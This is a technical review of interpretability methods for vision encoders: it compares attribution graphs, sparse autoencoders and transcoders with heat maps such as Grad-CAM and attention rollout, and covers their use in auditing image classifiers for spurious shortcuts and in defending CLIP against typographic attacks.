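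In a separate experiment, they used CLTs to correct a linear classifier trained on CLIP's representations of Waterbirds. They traced circuits for training pictures with water and with land, then removed every feature that appeared in only one of the two circuits. This raised accuracy on waterbirds with a land background from 48% to 71%, compared with 53% for an SAE. Accuracy on landbirds with a land background fell from 98% to 95%.

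These changes could partly come from a general shift towards answering "waterbird". Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy on landbirds with a water background, which would show whether this happened. Their selection may also remove features of the birds themselves, because most training pictures with water show waterbirds. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) avoids mixing bird and background features by placing the same 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaging the difference in DINOv2's representation.

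### Medical images

Shortcuts matter most where a wrong label can harm someone, as in medical imaging. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital markers, image resolution and patient demographics among the cues that models may use instead of signs of disease.

Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin lesions. Two influential SAE features responded to a red or pink hue in the background and counted as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers doubled the red channel of the images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

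Some of this response may not be a mistake, because the change reddens the lesion as well as the background, and some melanomas are red. Reddening only the surrounding skin would be a cleaner test. Dreyer and colleagues then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the embeddings along the direction for red, which reduced the loss on reddened melanomas from 20.6 to 5.1 percentage points.

Several studies from 2026 look for shortcuts in chest X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* examines a medical version of CLIP, and *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* looks for the attention heads behind a bias that comes from annotations. The second paper states that, as far as its authors know, nobody had previously identified the circuit behind a spurious correlation in a medical vision transformer.

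Fel and colleagues used an SAE to automatically identify spurious concepts in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and trained a classifier not to rely on them. In a test where a spurious concept was confounded with the diagnosis in the training data, the classifier's accuracy on the worst group reached its ceiling. An ordinary hospital dataset may contain many weaker spurious concepts, which would be harder to find.

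Their Waterbirds experiments also show why an audit may need repeating. When they penalised DINOv2 for using a fixed direction that represented the background, further training moved the background information to a different direction. An auditor who checked only the original feature would wrongly conclude that the shortcut was gone.

### Steps of an audit for unknown shortcuts

Together, these experiments suggest how an auditor could use attribution graphs to search for unknown shortcuts, though none of them is a complete search. The auditor would sample images, trace them, group recurring features, and test the suspicious ones on images with the suspected cue added or removed.

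**Sampling.** One picture per class is too few. If a bird feeder appears in 15% of hummingbird pictures, it will be absent from a single random picture 85% of the time, from all of ten pictures 20% of the time, and from all of twenty 4% of the time. The sample should also include pictures that score highly for the class but don't show it, like those Dreyer and colleagues used. If all the pictures come from the training source, a cue present in nearly all of them may look like part of the object.

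Tracing twenty pictures for each of 1,000 classes with the residual replacement model would take about 28 hours at five seconds per graph. Training the dictionaries takes longer. Dreyer and colleagues needed about six hours to train one SAE on CLIP ViT-B/16, so training one for each of twelve layers could take three days.

The graph may still miss the shortcut. If the SAE has no feature for graffiti, the graffiti's effect can pass through an error node, and the remaining nodes for wheels and containers look like a sensible explanation. An auditor should record how much each error node contributes and compare the pictures with the largest errors. Error vectors that point in a similar direction on many pictures may indicate a missing feature.

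Small dictionaries of readable features have the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) recovers 87.8% of a medical encoder's performance on downstream tasks with only ten features, but a shortcut could be in the part those features leave out.

Grouping circuits by class and counting how often each feature appears separates the features a model uses regularly from those it uses only in isolated cases. A person then has to judge which features are legitimate. Neuhaus and colleagues spent about 45 seconds per class judging ten components, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and found 322 spurious features in 233 classes after a second person had checked the results. Judging attribution graphs would probably take longer, since they have features at every layer.

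A dictionary might split graffiti into separate features for letters, bright paint and spray patterns, none of which recurs often enough to stand out. Automatic filters for readable features are also risky. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the usual measures of interpretability don't correlate with one another, so the shortcuts an auditor sees could depend on which measure the filter uses.

Switching off a feature shows whether the encoder uses it, but testing whether the feature's label is right requires new pictures. To test a graffiti label, one could use pictures of freight cars with the graffiti painted over, and of walls with and without graffiti. Editing pictures can introduce other changes, as in the melanoma test, and finding real ones takes time. For each of 100 cues, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 pictures that two people agreed showed the cue but not the object.

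They kept only pictures that at least two of four classifiers misclassified. These pictures are useful for comparing a model before and after a correction, but an error rate measured on them would be higher than the rate at which graffiti causes mistakes. To estimate that rate, an auditor would need a random sample of pictures with graffiti, including those the classifiers label correctly.

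## Attribution graphs compared with heat maps

To find out why a network labelled a picture "freight car", people usually start with a heat map, which colours each part of the picture by its importance to that label. Heat maps are older than attribution graphs and don't need a trained dictionary. Whether a graph is worth the extra work depends on what a heat map leaves out and whether the graph is more reliable.

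### Three kinds of heat map

The simplest heat map shows the input gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the class score (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*). This can miss important pixels. If a dog's fur has already raised the score as far as it can, slightly more fur barely changes it, so the gradient there is close to zero. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values, or averaging it along a path from a blank picture to the input image (integrated gradients), reduces this problem.

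Grad-CAM works with regions instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer gives a coarse grid of activations for each of many channels. With $A^k_{ij}$ for channel $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$, $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ and $Z$ for the number of positions, the method gives each channel a weight and adds up the weighted channels:

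$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

If one channel has weight 2 and activation 3 at some position, and another has weight −1 and activation 4, the map shows 6 − 4 = 2 there. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The score can be any differentiable output, so the method also works for CLIP's similarity between an image and a text.

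In a vision transformer, the patch tokens take the place of the grid. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 heat-map methods on eight networks, including ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16 classifier reads only the class token, so the final patch tokens receive no gradient, and the study used the normalised tokens entering the last layer instead. The averaging in $\alpha$ also fits transformers less well. The class token may draw on only a few patches, but Grad-CAM applies the same channel weights to every patch, so it can highlight a patch the class token ignored if that patch's activations resemble those of a patch the class token used.

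Attention rollout uses no gradients. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights over the heads in each layer, mix the resulting matrix $A_\ell$ equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiply across layers:

$$R_\ell = \tfrac12\,(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I.$$

The class token's row of the last matrix is the heat map. Suppose a two-layer encoder has a class token, a boat patch and a water patch, with these attention weights:

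| Receiving token | From class token | From boat | From water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token, layer 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Boat, layer 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Class token, layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Mixing in the identity matrix turns the three rows into (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The class token's final row is then

$$0.5\,(0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0.25) + 0.5\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.4) = (0.25,\ 0.425,\ 0.325).$$

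The water gets 0.325 although the class token doesn't attend to it in layer 2, because the boat patch had already attended to it in layer 1. Rollout would still give the water 0.325 if the value and output matrices in layer 1 turned everything from the water patch into zeros, even though the class token would then receive no information about the water. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) lists these matrices, the normalisation steps and the MLP layers as parts of the computation that rollout does not represent. The formula also contains no class score, so rollout produces the same map for "boat" and "dog".

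Abnar and Zuidema found that attention rollout worked better than raw attention. At the last layer of a six-layer text model, rollout scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

### The same heat map from different features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* argues that heat maps show where a model focuses and not what it has learned. Suppose two encoders both label a picture "freight car". The picture shows a graffiti-covered car standing on rails under an empty sky, and each feature contributes to the score as follows:

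| Encoder and feature | Side of the car | Wheels and rails | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "container" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A, "wheel" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **A, heat map** | **3** | **1** | **0** |
| B, "graffiti" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, "rail" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B, heat map** | **3** | **1** | **0** |

Adding up the contributions at each patch gives the same heat map for encoders A and B, even though A relies on the car and B relies on paint and a background cue. Encoder B might therefore label a painted wall beside a railway "freight car". A feature graph would show this difference, and also which earlier features activated "graffiti".

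Heat maps fail here because the graffiti and the car share a patch, so highlighting that patch doesn't show which of them the model used. If the graffiti were on a wall behind the car, an accurate heat map would be enough to reveal the problem. The residual replacement model, in contrast, sums each feature over the patches, so it loses the location information in the columns of this table.

### How reliable heat maps are

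A heat map can look plausible and yet be nearly independent of the network it is meant to explain. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector. A second test, using networks trained on shuffled labels, gave similar results.

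With gradient times input, the signs of the map became unrelated to those of the original as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird stayed visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. These tests used convolutional and simple fully connected networks, so they don't establish how the methods behave on vision transformers.

Deletion tests remove the highest-ranked parts of the picture first and track how fast the score falls. Insertion tests add those parts first to an empty picture and track how fast the score rises. *Learn to Rank* (2026) measures faithfulness as the difference between the areas under the two curves. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) uses a related measure on a vision transformer, blanking all 196 patches one at a time, once starting from the most important and once from the least important. On ImageNet, the gap between the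 two curves was 0.27 for rollout and 0.34 to 0.38 for three class-specific methods. On VOC pictures with two classes, it was 0.15 for rollout and 0.40 to 0.46 for the other three, probably because rollout does not separate the evidence for one class from that for the other.

Results can depend heavily on the test. Nishankar and colleagues measured faithfulness by changing 224 randomly chosen values at a time and correlating the effect on the output with the map. Every method scored between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between them were not significant. Such small changes may barely affect the output, since a picture has over 50,000 pixels. Their other tests separated the methods better. These are the results for ViT-B/16, except that most of the reported times are averages over all eight networks.

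| Method | Highest point inside the object's box | Share of the map on the object | Change under slight noise (lower is better) | Milliseconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 65% | 30% | 2.69 | 32 |
| Grad-CAM | 93% | 56% | 1.94 | 27 |
| Attention rollout | 64% | not measured | 0.09 | 41 |
| AttnLRP | 83% | not measured | 0.93 | 57 |
| Random | 61% | 18% | not measured | not measured |

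The first column makes every method look better than it is, because the boxes cover 59% of the average picture. Even a perfect location score would not show that a map is faithful. A map that correctly shows a network's reliance on the background would score badly.

A stable map can also be uninformative. Rollout is the most stable method in the table, but its highest point falls inside the box about as often as a random point does. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) includes constant maps as a control, which are perfectly stable but contain no information about the picture. Its three gradient-based methods predicted the effect of changes to the picture no better than the constant maps did, and mostly worse. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) recommends reading stability together with deletion and insertion scores.

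Explanations of vision transformers are still unstable. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), explanations of ViT-B/16 had a stability score of 0.14, and training the model to keep them consistent when a picture is flipped raised the score only to 0.27. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Its method adds random noise to a picture many times and keeps only the pixels that consistently rank as important or unimportant. This guarantees, up to a small chance of sampling error, that those rankings hold under any change to the picture below a certain size. Of the 12 explanation methods tested, layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which hides random parts of the picture, gave the best balance of stability, localization and faithfulness.

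### Whether feature graphs pass the same tests

An edge in an attribution graph is a gradient multiplied by the source feature's output, so it is closely related to gradient times input. Correcting the gradients makes the edges less noisy, but it doesn't remove the risk that Adebayo and colleagues found. A very active feature could rank highly in a graph regardless of what the later layers do with it, just as the bird's outline remained in the heat maps.

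One direct test of whether an attribution graph depends on what an encoder's later layers have learned would be to randomise those layers, trace the same image again and see whether the same features rank highest. None of the graph studies on image encoders reports this test. Their usual control, a circuit of randomly chosen features, shows that tracing beats chance in a trained network, but it doesn't test whether the graph changes when the learned weights are removed.

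Evidence from language models is a reason for caution about the dictionaries. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many cases, a language model could describe the features of the random copies about as well as those of the trained models. However, the features from random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular word-pieces and did not become more complex in later layers. The progression from colours to objects in image encoders might therefore be a better sign of learned features than readability scores, but confirming this would require running the same control on image encoders.

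Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They started each feature's output direction at random and required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start during training. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did equally well when used to edit facts in a language model. The restricted directions were not fully random, however, since a direction at that limit can have 36% of its squared length in a newly learned direction. With the directions completely fixed, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance, down from 85%.

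Training the directions clearly improves reconstruction in image encoders too. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that trained SAEs for DINOv2 and SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, explained more variance than SAEs with random output directions, while using fewer active features. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well reconstruction indicates that an SAE has found the true features, using artificial data built from known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%.

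The evidence on the connections in a graph is more encouraging. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how the features after a computation in a language model depend on the features before it. Even with ordinary SAEs, each later feature depended strongly on fewer earlier ones in trained models than in models with random weights. This measure therefore detects structure that comes from training, and it could be used to check graphs for image encoders.

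Graphs have done better on tests that resemble deletion. The residual replacement model's circuits recovered far more of the class score than random circuits, but mostly when the circuits were too large to read. *DifFRACT* removed single features from the original image generator and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. It reports agreement comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues found in a similar test on a language model.

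The stability of attribution graphs is largely untested. They may well be unstable, because shifting a crop by one patch can move information to different background tokens, and a small change can alter which features make the top k. Comparing the graph for an image with the graph for its mirror image would provide evidence about stability that the published scores cannot.

### Removing patches from Flickr30K photographs

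The closest direct comparison comes from a model that describes pictures in words. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders and SAEs for every layer of the language part of Gemma 3-4B. Both types had 40,960 features per layer, with 64 active at a time, and left about 5% of the variance unexplained.

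For a word in a caption of a Flickr30K photograph, they scored each patch $p$ by adding up its features over all layers $\ell$:

$$S_p = \sum_{\ell,i} z_{i,\ell,p}\;\big(d_{i,\ell}\cdot\nabla_{h_{\ell,p}}\,y\big).$$

Here $z$ is a feature's activation, $d$ the direction it writes, $h$ the MLP layer's output and $y$ the score of the word. The 1, 5 or 10 highest-scoring patches were then blanked. In the examples shown, the patches chosen with transcoders looked more relevant than those chosen with SAEs, and blanking them lowered the word's probability more. These are individual pictures, with no average over the dataset, so it is unclear how often this holds.

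Summing $z_i d_i$ over all features gives the dictionary's reconstruction of the MLP output, apart from a constant. A perfect SAE and a perfect transcoder would therefore give nearly the same patch scores if both used gradients from the original model. Any difference between their scores in the experiment must come from reconstruction errors, the constants, or the way the dictionaries change the gradients, not from one having more meaningful features. Multiplying the gradient by the real MLP output would give a similar heat map without a dictionary, but the experiment omits that baseline, as well as Grad-CAM and rollout.

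Damianos and colleagues also paired photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?". With these pairs, blanking the top patches had almost no effect. This confirms that the model didn't need the picture, but blanking any other patches would presumably have had no effect either.

The procedure carries over to a standalone image encoder more easily than the result does. The score $y$ could be CLIP's similarity between the image and a text, and the blanked patches could be chosen by a graph, by Grad-CAM or at random. The result is harder to carry over because the dictionaries in this study cover only the language part of the model. By the time a patch token reaches that part, the image encoder's attention has already mixed in information from other patches, and a graph of the encoder would have to account for that mixing.

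### Cost, readability and labels

Most gradient-based maps take 20 to 60 milliseconds to compute. Sliding a grey square over the picture and recording each drop in the score takes 11 seconds, longer than the few seconds the residual replacement model needs for a graph. But a graph also requires dictionaries trained in advance, and Damianos and colleagues needed about seven hours on one A100 graphics processor to train the dictionary for a single layer.

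A heat map needs no labels beyond the choice of output, and anyone can look at it, but the viewer has to guess what in the coloured region mattered. An attribution graph shows what mattered only after someone has named its features, which took 6,600 hand-written labels for the residual replacement model. Yang and colleagues still relied on human experts to pick the final circuit out of each graph.

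The feature names may be less precise than they look. In Damianos and colleagues' dictionaries, only 4 of 40,960 features were active for just one word-piece, and about half were active for 21 to 100. Requiring a feature to respond to only one word-piece is a strict standard, since a good "dog" feature should also respond to "puppy", but the counts suggest that one short label often leaves something out.

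Attribution graphs contain information that no heat map does. Damianos and colleagues used five measurements of the graphs, including path length and how evenly activity was spread over the features, to partly predict whether an answer described something not in the picture. The AUC was 0.68 on 150 answers (chance is 0.5), so the result is preliminary and the method is not yet a usable detector.

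### A heat map for each feature

The two approaches combine easily, because a heat map can start from a feature's activation instead of a class score. *SALVE* (2025) does this with a variant of Grad-CAM called Grad-FAM. Its maps for two SAE features in ViT-B/16 highlight a church building and a springer spaniel. Olson and colleagues made similar maps for a DINOv2 feature that responds to whales, and the maps highlight orcas and a grey whale.

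Such a map shows what activated the feature, not where the feature is active. The insertion test by Han and colleagues is the best evidence that single-feature maps are faithful, because *SALVE* and the paper by Olson and colleagues show only selected examples.

In the freight-car picture, separate maps for "graffiti" and "container" might cover the same patches, so that only the names distinguish the two features. An auditor can still use the maps to find a bad name. If the "graffiti" map covered the wheels but not the painted side, the name would probably be wrong. The method that produces these maps is unstable, and so are the maps, so an auditor should check several pictures before renaming a feature.

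## Unexplained error and skipped steps across the experiments

The experiments on image encoders replace different parts of the network and report accuracy in different units. The table compares four of these experiments for CLIP's Base-size encoders. The figures for Joseph and colleagues come from their TopK SAEs on the class token.

| | Joseph and colleagues | Chatzoudis and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* |
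|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part replaced | Residual stream, one layer at a time | All 12 MLP layers | All 12 MLP layers | Residual stream, 11 layers |
| Active features per token | 64 | 128 per layer | 1,024 per layer | Varies by layer |
| Explained variance | 84–95% | 91% | 92% | At least 85%, by a looser measure |
| Match with the encoder | Loss of 6.758 instead of 6.762 (last layer) | Same label for 64.8% of pictures | Same label for 90.2% of pictures | Circuits recover 82.3% of the class score |
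| Error nodes | No graph | No graph | No | Yes |
| Patches | Class token only | Separate | Averaged in the graph | Averaged in the graph |
| Attention | Original | Original | Original | Included only through gradients |

Only the two label percentages are roughly comparable. Both measure how often CLIP keeps its label when substitutes replace its MLP layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues' 64.8% comes from replacing the MLPs at the patches only, but including the class token hardly changes accuracy. The loss in the first column comes from replacing a single layer. The 82.3% is an average over circuits of many sizes, measured against the full graph, so it describes how well the tracing ranks features.

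Ding and colleagues' transcoders agree with CLIP far more often, probably partly because they keep eight times as many features active. They also have four times as many features per layer. The pictures may matter too. CLIP labels 74% of the icons correctly but only 62% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, so CIFAR-100 probably has more pictures whose label a small error can change. Training the same transcoders with k at 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 and testing them on the same pictures would separate these causes. It would also show how often the transcoders still agree with CLIP when k is low enough for a person to read the graph.

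Explained variance hardly distinguishes the two studies, at 91% and 92%, although their agreement with CLIP differs by 25 percentage points.

### Small errors with large effects

Explained variance gives the most weight to the directions in which an activation varies most, but a label may depend on directions that vary little. Suppose a token's vector varies in only two directions, one that represents brightness and has a variance of 99, and one that separates dogs from cats and has a variance of 1. A substitute that reproduces brightness perfectly and drops the other direction explains 99% of the variance but loses the distinction between dogs and cats. A substitute that misses half of the variance in brightness but reproduces the other direction perfectly keeps that distinction, though it explains only 50.5% of the variance.

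CLIP shows the same mismatch. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the class token's MLPs in every layer, the image embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.984 to the originals, and 10.4% of the labels changed. Replacing the patches' MLPs in layers 7 to 11 kept the embeddings closer to the originals, at 0.990, but changed 15.0% of the labels. The KL divergence from CLIP's label probabilities also rose, from 0.034 to 0.079. Both tests used the same encoder and pictures, so the direction of the error must have mattered as well as its size.

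Embedding similarity is just as unreliable for comparing studies. It fell to 0.923 when Ding and colleagues replaced all twelve MLP layers, but only to 0.957 when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced them at the patches. By this measure, Chatzoudis and colleagues' substitute is better, even though it kept only 64.8% of the labels.

Random errors would do much less damage. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random vector has on average 1/768 of its squared length along any one direction. An error that points exactly along the direction separating two labels is therefore about 28 times as large in that direction as a typical random error of the same length.

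The errors of these dictionaries vary across layers and tokens, which suggests that they have some structure. Chatzoudis and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes its largest errors in the middle layers, and Ro and colleagues' SAE makes unusually small ones on outlier tokens. According to the scaling formula in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, some error would remain however large the dictionary is. In that study's apple circuit, the error node seems to play a large part at the step where the Granny Smith feature first appears.

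This evidence shows where the errors are, but not what they contain. One useful test would be to add each error vector to the encoder's activation, then add a random vector of the same length instead, and compare how many labels change. If the real errors changed many more labels, they would contain information that the encoder uses. Training a second dictionary on the errors could then show whether the same directions recur across pictures.

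### The same output by different steps

People can use an attribution graph to support three different claims:

- The substitute gives the same output as the encoder.
- The circuit, the small part of the graph that people read, gives that output by itself.
- The circuit reaches the output through the same intermediate steps as the encoder.

Evidence for one claim may be only weak evidence for the others. Ding and colleagues' transcoders usually preserve CLIP's label, but their circuits recover almost none of the answer without other features. The residual replacement model's circuits recover more of the output, at least when they are large. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* points out that this kind of recovery score depends only on the final output and doesn't show whether the circuit reflects the encoder's internal computation, so it also reports the causality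 score.

Two models can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it in different steps. For example, a program can multiply two whole numbers by repeated addition or by long multiplication. Both methods always give the right product, so nobody could tell from the products which one the program used.

This may not matter for predicting the encoder's outputs, but it matters a great deal for changing the encoder by removing an intermediate feature, because the encoder may not use the feature that the graph shows.

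### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A feature in a CLT can write to every later MLP layer, so the graph needs only one node for a feature that several layers gradually strengthen. But writing to later layers also lets the CLT predict a late result directly from early inputs, without representing the intermediate result that the original network uses.

A group of interpretability researchers demonstrated this with a network whose computation they knew exactly, because they had set its weights by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first MLP layer calculates four intermediate values:

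$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer combines them:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If both pairs differ, two of the intermediate values are 1 and the output *i* is 1. Otherwise *i* is 0. Each value has its own direction in the residual stream.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table. Four of these each activate for one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and the other four each activate for a case in which one of the pairs is equal. A graph of this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to *i*, with no contribution from *e*, *f*, *g* or *h*. Ordinary transcoders,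 trained separately for each layer's output, did recover the second step.

An intervention shows that the CLT's explanation is wrong. For the input (1, −1, −1, 1), *e* and *h* are both 1, so *i* is 1. Deleting *e* before the second layer changes the real network's output to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, but according to the CLT it should make no difference.

The training objective encourages this shortcut. With JumpReLU, the sparsity penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output directions. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to a single layer have lengths that add up to 4. The penalty also levels off for strongly active features, so one early feature that writes to many layers tends to incur a smaller penalty than several features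 that represent the real steps.

Chatzoudis and colleagues' JumpReLU version uses this penalty. Their TopK versions have no penalty, so features can write to additional layers without being penalized. Every layer keeps 128 active features regardless, so skipping a step would not make those CLTs sparser, although it could still improve their reconstruction. The incentive to skip steps is probably weaker than in the toy model, but no term in the training objective discourages it.

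### Evidence from language models

The same researchers looked for signs of skipping in GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders, with about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. This would be expected if the CLT moves work into early features.

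In graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model, nearly all the positive contributions to the predicted word came from the first two layers with a CLT, but from all layers about equally with per-layer transcoders. This comparison is weaker because the two kinds of transcoder came from different projects, so some of the difference could be due to their size or training.

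They also examined how Gemma predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence's list of what a user may do. The per-layer graph contains features for words about selling and for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling", and similar suppression had a similar effect on an invented licence. The model therefore seems to use general knowledge of grammar even on a text it has memorised. The CLT graph has no equivalent of the verb features, so in that graph the answer looks like pure recall.

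Readers raised several objections, including that a single MLP layer could compute the toy function, so a one-step explanation might be good enough. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the network solved the task, and this network used two steps. That reply is convincing for anyone who plans to intervene on those steps.

Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on numbers other than 1 and −1. For the input (3, −1, 1, 1), the real network outputs 2, although *c* and *d* are equal. A lookup table learned from the 16 original inputs might not give the same answer. The researchers liked the suggestion but maintained that two different circuits could agree even on unfamiliar inputs.

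A third objection was that the licence example might only show that one CLT missed one feature. This is a fair criticism of the example, but not of the argument about the training objective. The researchers acknowledged that nobody knows Gemma's true computation, so the CLT could be right about the licence, and the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. A lookup table is also unusually easy to learn for a toy model with 16 inputs. There are far too many possible pictures for a complete table, although a CLT could still learn shortcuts for common patterns.

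The most direct remedy is to penalise the output directions for each layer separately, so that writing to four layers is penalised as much as using four features. One reader had already tried this on the language model Qwen 3. It barely changed how active features were distributed over the layers and made training harder to tune. This informal result suggests that the penalty is not the whole explanation.

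Another option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In a 12-layer encoder, restricting features to their own layer and the next two would cut the number of decoder matrices from 78 to 33. Features could still skip a step within that range, but not jump from the first layer to the last.

### A test for image encoders

Chatzoudis and colleagues' experiments on CLIP do not show whether its CLTs skip steps. They measure how well the CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs, whether CLIP keeps its label, and how much each layer contributes. A CLT that skips steps could do well on all three.

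The contribution scores attribute most of an MLP output at patch tokens to features from the same layer, which is some evidence against widespread skipping. Early layers have a larger share at the class token, but this is only weak evidence for skipping because much of that share may come from the part of the output that is the same for every image.

A better test would start from a computation whose steps are fairly well understood, such as the curve circuit in the supervised vision transformer. In that circuit, a line detector at layer 1 feeds a simple curve detector at layer 2, which feeds a more complex one at layer 3. A researcher could train a CLT and per-layer transcoders of the same size on this encoder and trace the layer 3 detector on artificial pictures of curves. They could then remove the simple curve detector's direction from the original encoder's residual stream after layer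 2. If the layer 3 detector stopped responding, that would show the encoder uses the intermediate step, and a CLT graph that led directly from lines to the complex curve would have skipped it.

A quicker check is to compare the number of active features per layer in JumpReLU versions of both substitutes. This wouldn't work with TopK, which fixes that number in advance.

### Circuits made from the encoder's own parts

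*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska et al., April 2026) avoids reconstruction errors by looking for circuits among a vision transformer's own attention heads and MLP layers instead of using a replacement model. With every connection in place, the graph is the original encoder, so it needs no error nodes.

To find the circuit for a class such as "zebra", they take 128 pictures that the encoder labels correctly and a second version of each, in which an image generator has replaced the animal with plausible background. For each connection in turn, they substitute the value from the picture without the zebra and measure how much the "zebra" score changes. If the change is below a threshold, they keep the substituted value while testing the rest. The remaining connections form the circuit.

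Testing every pair of components would take too long, so all the heads in a layer share one receiving node but still send their outputs separately. With twelve layers of twelve heads, this leaves about 2,000 possible connections.

In the supervised vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections, or about 200, kept nearly perfect accuracy on their class. They were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits found by the best gradient-based method that Żukowska and colleagues tested. This is strong evidence that a small part of the network can produce the output. However, the accuracy covers only pictures of the target class, so a circuit that answered "zebra" for every picture would also score 100% on the zebra class. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by joining the circuits for two classes and checking that the combination can tell the classes apart.

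The method found different circuits for the same class when the search was repeated with different samples of pictures. Their overlap was 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. At 0.6, two circuits of 200 connections each share 150. Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable, and using more pictures made the results more consistent. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the encoder has several routes to the same answer. If so, a circuit can be sufficient and contain only real steps, yet leave out other steps the encoder takes.

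They also used circuits to defend OpenCLIP against typographic attacks, treating the picture with added text as the original and the clean picture as the altered version. For each component in the circuit, they calculated the average change that the text causes and subtracted activity in that direction. With large text, the share of pictures that OpenCLIP labelled with the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. They chose the strength of the intervention to achieve a reduction of about 90%, so the effect on clean-picture accuracy is more informative than the reduction. That accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, but it fell from 57.1% to 49.9% when the circuit came from text placed around the border.

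Interventions outside the circuit did not reduce these attacks without seriously harming accuracy. The circuits were less specific in another test, where OpenCLIP matched pictures to captions and some wrong captions contained words for weapons. Intervening on weapon circuits reduced the rate at which OpenCLIP chose those captions from 11.7% to about 5%, but intervening on random connections also reduced the rate, to about 9%.

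Audits that use the painted-over pictures can miss an encoder's reliance on the background. The pictures keep the original background, so connections that carry only background information have nearly the same value in both versions, and the search removes them. Żukowska and colleagues intended this because they wanted circuits for the object itself. But a circuit for "hummingbird" would then leave out a bird feeder in the background, even if the encoder relied on it. To find that shortcut, an auditor would have to paint over the feeder instead.

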